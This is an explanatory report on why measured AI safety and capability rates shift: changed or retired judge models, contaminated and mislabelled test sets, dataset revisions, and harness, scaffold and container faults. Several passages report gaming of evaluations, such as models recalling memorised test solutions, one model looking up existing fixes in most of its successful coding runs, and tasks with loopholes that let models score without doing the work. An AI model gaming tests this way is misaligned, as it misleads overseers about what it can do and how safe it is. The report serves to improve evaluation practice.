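The serving software can change a verdict through rounding. Computers round after each step of a long calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may change when the provider moves the model to new chips or processes more customers' requests together. This rarely matters when one score is much more likely than the others, but if a 3 and a 4 are almost equally likely for request 417, it can change which one the judge gives. Providers can also store the weights with fewer digits to save money, which alters the calculation more.

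A change to the model's hidden instructions is another possible cause. If a provider adds a sentence to the system prompt, the text that precedes every request, the judge may become more cautious or more talkative even though its weights are unchanged.

Filters are a particular danger for safety tests because safety judges routinely process harmful text. If the provider installs a stricter filter, it may block some of the assistant's worst answers before they reach the judge. The harness then gets no verdict for those answers and, if it was carelessly written, counts them as harmless. If this happens to six of the 11 answers that the judge flagged in March, the reported rate falls from 1.1% to 0.5%, even though the judge's weights are the same and the assistant is as harmful as before.

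Providers can also change which settings are available. Many testers set the temperature to zero to make verdicts more repeatable. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones in July 2026, so a team that moves to a newer Google model may not be able to keep exactly the same grading procedure.

### What happens when a pinned model retires

Even an exact version pin works only as long as the provider offers the model. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as the point when a model is turned off completely and its address no longer works. A test script that called the model after that would stop with an error, so the failure would be hard to miss.

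Google has since begun to redirect requests instead. According to its changelog, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026 and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August, so the name referred to that model for only eight weeks. The changelog contains no earlier warning, although Google may have contacted customers in other ways. On the same day, Google also began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash.

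Gemini 2.5 Pro has lasted much longer, but its users have had trouble knowing how long they could rely on it. In June 2026, Google listed 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date. On 18 September, it restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November, it deprecated 2.5 Pro and gave users 29 days' notice that requests for it would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to the copy of Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

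The substitute is a different product rather than a newer edition of the same one. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that customers who chose a Pro model will get one from the faster Flash range, while those who chose 2.5 Flash will get Flash-Lite, Google's cheapest current text model. A company that had measured the error rates of 2.5 Pro as a judge would have no such figures for the model that replaced it under the same name.

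Google's policy also depends on where a customer rents the model, and shutdown dates can differ too. Google Cloud's *model versions*, which documents a separate Google service, warns that a request for a retired model typically returns an error. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a user noticed that one Google service listed no shutdown date for that model while another listed 20 October 2026. A company should record the service as well as the model name. For safety testing, it should prefer a service that returns an error for a retired model, because a failed test can't produce a misleading percentage.

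### A test for a changed judge

The company can look for a hidden change by comparing a sample of the judge's present behaviour with a stored sample of its past behaviour. One changed verdict isn't enough evidence, because most judges vary a little from run to run. A permutation test, a standard statistical method, shows whether the difference between the past and present samples is larger than this ordinary variation.

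Suppose that in March the company had the judge score 50 answers 20 times each and stored the 1,000 scores. In September it repeated the exercise with the same prompt and settings. The answer to request 417 got a 3 in 18 of the March runs and a 4 in two. In September it got a 3 in 11 runs and a 4 in nine.

1. The company measures the gap. The share of 4s has risen from 10% to 45%, a gap of 35 points. (For an answer with more than two different scores, it would add up the differences in each score's share and halve the total.)
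2. It puts all 40 scores for request 417 in one pile and deals them at random into two piles of 20, as if the date made no difference. It then measures the gap between these piles.
3. It repeats the shuffle thousands of times. A gap of at least 35 points, in either direction, appears in about 3% of shuffles.
4. It combines the answers. Among 50 answers, one or two could easily show such a gap by luck. The company therefore averages the real gap over all 50, shuffles the scores within each answer, and averages the shuffled gaps in the same way. If fewer than 1% of the shuffled averages are as large as the real one, it concludes that the judge has changed.

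The September run requires 1,000 short calls, as many as the safety test. The company should spread the runs over several days in both months. Otherwise it might mistake the effects of temporary heavy load on the provider's servers for a new model.

A positive result doesn't show what caused the change, which could be new weights, new software, a hidden instruction or a filter. The company also needs human labels to tell whether the judge has become better or worse. A negative result doesn't rule out a change, because the judge may have changed only on kinds of answer that are missing from the 50. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test items and send them to the old model.

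The same method can detect a substituted model if the weights are public. Suppose the company rents an openly available judge from a hosting firm. It can run its own copy for a day, collect 20 scores per answer, and compare them with the firm's. This would reveal a cheaper substitute from the first day of the contract, whereas comparing the firm's March and September scores would miss a substitute used all along.

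### What the remedies cost

The most thorough remedy is for a company to download an open-weight judge, record its hash and run it on its own machines, where it can keep the judge for as long as it likes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models for new projects, and want researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its prompt and settings. A company that runs its own judge has to pay for suitable hardware and people to maintain it, and may have to accept lower accuracy if the best judge for its purpose is available only as a hosted service.

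Storing the assistant's answers for later rescoring is far cheaper. Pozzobon and colleagues could study the effect of Perspective API's updates only because other researchers had released their models' outputs. The stored file will contain the most harmful things the assistant wrote, so the company has to restrict access to it. The company can grade these old answers with a new judge, but storing them doesn't help it grade new answers with a judge that has been retired.

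For that reason, the company should run both judges on both sets of answers while the old judge is still available. Recall that its rate fell from 1.1% in March to 0.6% in September, after a change of assistant and a change of judge. Suppose the four possible combinations give these numbers of harmful answers out of 1,000:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| March assistant | 11 | 7 |
| September assistant | 10 | 6 |

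The new judge flags four fewer answers than the old one for either version of the assistant. The new assistant gets one fewer flag than its predecessor from either judge. So most of the apparent improvement came from the change of judge, and the remaining difference of one answer is well within chance. Real counts will rarely separate the two effects this clearly, but testing the two extra combinations takes only 2,000 more verdicts.

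Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash were available together for 36 days before Google redirected requests for the older model, and Google's changelog gave no deadline in advance. A company that waits for a retirement notice may be too late to do the overlap run, so it should do it as soon as the provider releases a likely successor.

None of this lets an outsider check the original result. To repeat the March test, an auditor needs the March judge, and the provider may refuse access even before retiring it. Since September 2026, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro has been available only to customers who had already used it. Tested models also become unavailable, and METR could not re-run some older ones on its revised tasks. Providers could keep retired versions available to approved auditors, but they would have to reserve hardware, maintain old software and decide who qualifies.

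A provider that doesn't want this responsibility could hand the model to someone else. Hartmann and colleagues point to Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. They have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, and suggest it could pass the project to a group able to maintain it. They think a release would put little burden on Jigsaw, though they have no inside knowledge of its legal or technical constraints.

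### Should a company keep using an old judge?

If the company keeps an old judge and grades every version of its assistant with the same weights, prompt and software, it knows that a change in the rate didn't come from replacing the judge. An auditor with the same files can repeat the calculation years later.

But the auditor would also repeat the judge's mistakes. A frozen copy of the 2020 version of Perspective API would still rate a sentence about arthropods as toxic. People invent new slurs and coded expressions, and attackers find new ways to phrase requests, so a judge that was adequate when the company chose it can gradually miss more harm. The assistant's developers may also learn which answers the judge lets through and, perhaps without intending to, train the assistant to produce them. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its model, but object that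 it did so without version numbers or a record of changes.

The company can keep the old judge for measuring trends and use the most accurate judge it has for the claim about its current product. If the old judge gives 1.0% and the new one 2.4%, the company shouldn't publish the lower figure just because it matches last year's method. It should withdraw the claim of "fewer than 2%" until human readers have checked the answers that the two judges scored differently.

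## Test datasets: contamination, wrong labels and revisions

Even with a good judge that stays unchanged, a company can get a misleading rate because of problems with the test dataset. The assistant may have trained on some of the 1,000 requests, some requests may have wrong labels, or someone may have changed the dataset between two tests.

### How contamination hides harmful answers

A test is contaminated if the model trained on its items or on close copies of them. In a mathematics test, the model may then remember answers instead of working them out. Ordinary safety training, which shows the model harmful requests along with good refusals, can contaminate a refusal test. If the training requests include the test requests, the model may learn to refuse those and still answer new harmful requests.

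Suppose the company took 800 of its 1,000 requests from published datasets and its staff wrote the other 200 for this test.

| Requests | Number | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 800 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Newly written | 200 | 8 | 4.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% |

Users write their own requests, so the 4.0% rate is probably a better guide to what they will experience, and it is twice the claimed limit. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 200 is about 1.7% to 7.7%, so the claim could still be true, but the 1.1% rate no longer supports it.

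*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that most safety tests stay the same after release and that their data may leak into safety training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new tests into code repositories, forums and other datasets, so even a test with restricted access can leak indirectly.

Contamination can raise scores a lot on capability tests, which measure what a model can do. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those tests and the clean one 42.5%.

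### Searching the training data

An overlap search looks for test items in the training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) searched a collection of safety training data for prompts from three refusal tests. The collection contained 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 harmful prompts from XSTest. The paper's BeaverTails scores use only the 804 prompts that didn't overlap.

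A match between a test item and the training data doesn't always mean that the test leaked. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian language model, reports 73 matches among roughly 15,000 test items. The developers read all 73. In 42 cases, the training data contained material from a test or an old exam. The other 31 were standard legal wording or well-known cultural references. None of the matches was in the safety tests.

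An overlap search can also miss leaks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, solution fragments and synthetic data based on a test can remain after a developer deletes every exact copy. To catch paraphrases, a developer can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for AI agents, used this method and found no close match for at least 99.7% of its test instructions. Similarity alone doesn't show whether an overlap raised the score, so the researchers also trained the classifier on filtered data and saw no consistent drop in its score.

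All these searches require access to the training data, so a company that builds its assistant on another firm's model can usually search only the data it added itself.

### Canary strings and memory tests

A canary string is a long random code that dataset creators put in their files. Developers can delete any training document that contains the code, and a tester can ask a finished model to complete it. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a file with that code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for datasets posted online. But someone who pastes 50 harmful prompts into a forum will probably leave out the code, and then neither method works.

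A tester can also ask the model about the test items. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about a coding test, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and the exact correction when given only the task's ID number.

Even hidden marking rules may leak. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four vocal ranges that a hidden music test checks, although the task instructions mention none of them. This is weaker evidence of a leak than a reproduced correction, because vocal ranges are standard textbook material.

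A model that fails to recall a test item may still have trained on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that further training by reinforcement learning can hide the traces that detection methods rely on. Refusal tests are especially hard to check for contamination because the correct response to almost every item is some version of "I can't help with that", which doesn't show whether the model has seen the item before. The tester has to check whether the model has memorized the request instead.

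### Comparing old questions with new ones

A held-out test uses questions that the model can't have seen. It needs no access to the training data, and it directly measures the effect of contamination on the score. It is difficult to make the new questions comparable to the old ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. All nine classifiers with reported accuracy on both sets did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

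Some of these gaps come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts (38%) are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones (about 7%), so a classifier that let everything through would score more than 30 points lower on the new prompts even without contamination. The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, though. Young's overall figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

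The prompts also differ in style. The public ones often ask openly for something harmful, while Young wrote many of his to sound like ordinary business or research requests. He accepts that he can't prove contamination. The classifiers may instead be bad at recognising disguised requests.

Models can also score differently on a public test and on fresh prompts because the two measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found five well-known models that scored at least 93% on an established safety leaderboard but refused fewer than 70% of newly generated harmful prompts. The paper attributes this gap to the leaderboard combining different qualities in one score. HELM Safety, another leaderboard, also combines different qualities, because its average includes a test that penalises models for refusing harmless requests.

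The best way to make old and new questions comparable is to write them together and divide them at random. MLCommons did this for *AILuminate* (2025), a general safety test with 24,000 prompts. It assigned half to a practice set for developers and half to a confidential set for official grading, and published a tenth of the practice set. If a model does much better on the practice prompts, a difference in style is unlikely to be the reason. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can add to the official set to check for overfitting.

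*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test for medical advice, shows that splitting a test into public and private cases can reveal severe contamination. Its developers published 30% of the cases and deliberately contaminated two systems with them. One received the published cases and the expert answers in its prompt, and the other was trained on them. Both were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the private 70%. The gap would probably be smaller for a model whose huge training set included each case only once.

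Held-out sets also have to be large. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that common safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an assistant gives no harmful answers to 100 new prompts, its true rate could still be about 3%, so a test of that size can't support a claim of "fewer than 2%".

The evidence on contamination in safety tests is still thin. Researchers have found test prompts in safety training data and large gaps in results between public and new prompts. But none of these studies shows that leaked prompts lowered a commercial assistant's measured rate of harmful answers, or by how much.

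### Wrong labels in capability tests

Each test item comes with a reference that the tester treats as correct, such as an answer, a program that checks the answer, or the label "harmful". If the reference is wrong, the test can mark a good answer as a failure or a bad one as a success. Two of the best-documented cases of such errors are in capability tests.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests are run to check whether it works. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, a fix could pass the tests only if it was written in a particular way, such as with a function name that wasn't in the task description. In 18.8%, the tests covered features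 that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model kept failing. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit.

Contamination can hide this kind of flaw. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

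Epoch AI, a research institute, found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of very difficult mathematics. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

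These tests measure capability rather than safety, but a developer may cite a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release because it can't do something dangerous. A test that rejects correct answers then makes the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a company's rules require stronger safeguards for any model that can solve more than 60% of 100 hacking tasks, but the checks for 30 of the tasks wrongly reject every solution. A model that solves 56 of the other 70 scores 56% and avoids the extra safeguards, even though it solved 80% of the tasks with working checks. It might still rank correctly against other models despite the error.

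OpenAI uses capability results in this way under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. The article concerns SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some checks let incomplete solutions pass, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

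### Wrong labels in safety tests

Safety labels are harder to audit because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying written safety policies, reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. Three human auditors had to agree on each change, but they saw the system's reasoning and reviewed only cases where it had flagged a violation and disagreed with the original label. The system also applied policies from MLCommons and OpenAI, so some changes may reflect a different definition of harm.

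The definition matters even more for jailbreaks. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful answer is also accurate and usable. It rejected 26 of the 51 attacks counted as successes in JailbreakBench and none of the 77 in another dataset, JailbreakQR. The paper calls these rejections disagreements, not proven errors. Under the assistant's policy, a poison recipe may count as harmful help even if it wouldn't work.

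Some labels are plainly wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examined four apparent mistakes by a refusal detector on harmless JailbreakBench requests and found that in three of them, the response was a clear refusal labelled "no refusal". Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

Other safety datasets are largely reliable. Five reviewers read every item in *ATBench* (2026), a set of records of AI agents' actions, before its release. They switched only five labels between "safe" and "unsafe", but made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the type of risk, failure or harm. A company could reasonably rely on the original safe and unsafe labels, but should be careful with claims about one type of harm.

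If 100 of the assistant's 1,000 requests were actually harmless, its rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2% (11 out of 900). Wrong labels matter much more in the data that the company uses to measure its judge's errors. Suppose the judge is perfect, but 10 of the 1,000 answers that human labellers marked harmless are actually harmful. The judge flags those 10, and the company concludes that the judge has a false positive rate of 1%. When the company corrects the assistant's 1.1% for these supposed false alarms, it gets about 0.1%, roughly a tenth of the correct figure.

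### Revisions under the same name

Correcting a dataset improves it, but also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Suppose the editors of the assistant's dataset drop 50 requests as ambiguous and add 50 new ones. The dataset keeps its name and still has 1,000 requests. The company uses the same judge in March and September, and counts these harmful answers:

| Requests | March assistant | September assistant |
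|---|---|---|
| 950 in both versions | 5 | 5 |
| 50 that the editors dropped | 6 | – |
| 50 that the editors added | – | 0 |
| Reported rate | 1.1% | 0.5% |

On the 950 shared requests, each assistant gave five harmful answers, a rate of 0.53%, so these requests provide no evidence that the assistant improved. The reported rate more than halved because the dropped requests were the ones the March assistant handled worst.

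The comparison is valid only if the shared requests have the same wording and the company applies the same labels to both sets of answers. It also can't show how the September assistant would have handled the dropped requests. If the March assistant is still available, the company should run both assistants on all 1,050 requests, as METR did with some older models when it revised its task suite. The shared requests are the oldest, so a new assistant is more likely to have trained on them. If it improves only on the shared requests, the company should suspect contamination.

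Removing duplicates can change a rate in the same way. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, at 16% by the looser definition.

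*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found 38 redundant questions in its set of 200 on hazardous biology, chemistry and laboratory work. One group contained 12 near-copies. A model that answers one of these badly will probably answer most of the others badly too. If six of the assistant's 11 harmful answers came from copies of one request, keeping only one copy would cut the rate from 1.1% to 0.6%. Duplicates also make the usual confidence interval too narrow, because 1,000 requests with many copies contain less information than 1,000 different ones.

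Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how to handle small corrections. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two of its hardest problems. For one, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. For the other, the question was wrong and the old answers were useless, so Epoch reran the models, but only those that had scored above 10%. A few weaker models may therefore have scores that are slightly too low. This part of the test has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch listed the changes with their dates and gave the test a new version number.

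Without a version number, readers can mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. In April 2025, Epoch measured OpenAI's o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, far below OpenAI's own result from December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* pointed out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since then. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290, and might have given the model better software or more computing time. Comparing results on only the problems in both sets would have ruled out the difference in problems as an explanation.

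### Private or public test sets

Keeping a test private makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. Errors in the test affected published scores until Epoch reviewed the problems itself.

By contrast, anyone can inspect the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which allowed one person to audit it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Nobody was required to act on the audit, and when OpenAI first recommended the test, its maintainers had not replied to the auditor's report of the problem.

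Private tests are also usually visible to some outside company. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the company that runs it, and that company could keep them. For data security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of a firm other than DeepSeek.

For a safety claim with a fixed limit, the official test should be mostly private, because a developer can easily use published requests to reach a low rate without making the product safer. The company could write 2,000 requests and keep a random 1,000 for official tests. It could publish 100 of the others so that outsiders can judge their quality, and pay independent reviewers to check the labels of the private ones under a confidentiality agreement. AI models can now do some of this checking. In Epoch's case, an AI-assisted review flagged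 serious errors in about a third of the problems before human experts completed the work. The company would also have to replace some private requests regularly, and run the old and new sets together each time.

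## Harnesses, scaffolds and computing environments

A company can get a different rate from the same judge and the same 1,000 requests if the harness changes. Tests of AI agents have more parts that can fail, because an agent also depends on its scaffold and the computer it works on.

### Which faults make a model look safer

Most harness faults stop a model from finishing a task. In a test of dangerous abilities such as hacking, an unfinished task usually counts as a failure, so the model looks safer than it is. The same happens in a refusal test if the harness counts a missing answer as harmless. A fault that helps the model, such as leaving the solution where the model can find it, makes the model look more dangerous.

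| Setting | Example of a fault | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Adds a safety reminder that the product doesn't have | Safer |
| Answer parser | Rejects a working hack because of a stray space | Safer |
| Answer parser | Counts unreadable refusals as harmful | More dangerous |
| Token and time limits | Cut off long answers before the harmful part | Safer |
| Retries | Don't repeat a run after the provider's server fails | Safer |
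| Retries | Give the agent a second try after a real failure | More dangerous |
| Tools | A tool the agent needs is missing or broken | Safer |
| Tools | Internet access lets the agent look up the solution | More dangerous |
| Memory | Deletes the agent's earlier reasoning | Safer |
| Container resources | Too little memory, so programs crash | Safer |
| Inference software | Rounds numbers differently | Either |

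Under the earlier rule, a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves more than 60% of 100 hacking tasks. Suppose a model solves 58 tasks and fails 36, and the test computer crashes on the other six. If the company counts the crashes as failures, the score is 58% and the model avoids the safeguards. If it leaves them out, the score is 58 out of 94, or 61.7%, and the model needs the safeguards. If the model would have solved all six, the score would be 64%. The company should rerun the six tasks or, if it can't, publish the range of possible scores, from 58% to 64%.

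Leaving out the missing runs doesn't always correct the error. Refusals are usually short and harmful help is often long, so a time limit tends to remove harmful answers. If the assistant would have given 22 harmful answers in 1,000 runs but 11 of them time out, the company counts 11 harmful answers out of 989 and reports a rate of 1.1%, although the true rate is 2.2%.

Such gaps occur in published results too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 coding problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Running the other 23 could have changed the score by a few points in either direction.

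Retries can inflate a score. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task and the harness restarts every failed run once, the measured success rate rises to 51% (1 − 0.7²). The harness should restart only runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### How scaffolds and answer formats change safety scores

Gringras tested the effect of scaffolds by putting the same 2,617 questions to six models in four ways. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. In the direct setup, the model simply answered. In ReAct, it reasoned in steps and could use a calculator, a notepad and a text search. In the multi-agent setup, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, worked on each separately and combined the results.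 Gringras registered his hypotheses before collecting data and analysed 60,112 answers.

| Setup | Safe answers | Difference from direct, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

The differences for the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

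Part of that loss probably came from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the separate steps of map-reduce rarely received the answer options. Gringras repeated 200 questions with the options included at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 then gave 186 safe answers, compared with 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 189 when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 regained 40% of its loss, but Llama 4 regained none. The new version also told the models to consider the options, so the experiment can't show how much the options alone contributed.

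Under map-reduce, the average rate at which five models resisted sycophancy rose by only 0.4 points, but some individual models changed much more. Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that uses map-reduce therefore can't rely on the average to predict how its own model will change.

The answer format can also change which model looks best. On questions with answer options, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often, at 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Opus. On the same questions without options, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. The scoring method changed along with the format, so the judge may explain part of this reversal. Removing the options can also lower scores, as it did on general knowledge questions, where accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

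Gringras tested the effect of the prompt template separately by changing only the instructions and keeping the number of steps the same. The most strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias test, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). The models had become too cautious. When the passage contained the answer, they replied that it was unknown 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%, and these replies were scored as errors.

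The rule for scoring unreadable answers can reverse a finding. Gringras's main analysis counts them as unsafe, and under that rule ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points. When he excluded them, ReAct raised the score by 0.6 points. In a side experiment, a bug in his parser created a false gap of 48 points. He found the error by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

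He also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced 2,000 of the sycophancy answers he had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro. The March 2026 version of his paper reported that all three scaffolds improved resistance to sycophancy. The revised version leaves out those 2,000 answers and finds a statistically significant improvement only for the multi-agent scaffold.

### Memory limits and internet access

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. That share fell to 2.1% with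 three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one, but crashes explain only part of the increase. Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more than that, the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory.

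Neither limit is wrong, but an attacker can rent a bigger computer. If a company claims that its model can't carry out serious hacking, testing the model in a small container makes the claim look stronger than it is. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two levels are about the same.

Memory matters less on some tests, such as SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, possibly because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this formally.

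Internet access can make a model look more capable than it is. The software company Cursor checked how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved problems in SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked most internet access and hid each project's later history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These are Cursor's own figures, and Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

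### How METR separated a change of tasks from a change of software

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the harness.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of the time a person needs, and 13 both. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

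METR also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had one. The others were no longer publicly available, would have needed major changes to the scaffold (as with GPT-2 and GPT-3), or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

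The new results implied faster progress. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days under the old version (95% interval 129 to 211) and every 131 days under the new one (107 to 161). These rates correspond to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

To find out how much of this came from the harness, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives the time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

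| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | 6 (3–12) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | 56 (32–90) | 57 (30–101) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | – | – |

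For o3, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 minutes in Inspect. The tasks therefore had more effect than the harness, though the size of each effect depends on which change is made first. Overall, METR also attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and it thinks the faster trend reflects a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

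The intervals for the two harnesses overlap for every model, but the harness could still have had an effect. The intervals mostly reflect how much the estimate would vary with a different set of tasks, and both harnesses used the same tasks. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task, which is a more sensitive test. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 122 minutes against 164, looks larger but wasn't statistically significant.

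A small difference between harnesses can still determine whether a model crosses a fixed limit. If a company required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 90 minutes, o3 would need them if measured with Vivaria (94 minutes) but not with Inspect (78 minutes).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives newer estimates, which also reflect a correction to the analysis in March 2026.

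### Why the same model can answer differently at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, the rounding differences described earlier can change the answer to an identical request. Servers process requests in groups called batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for one batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in a different batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the difference doesn't come from random sampling.

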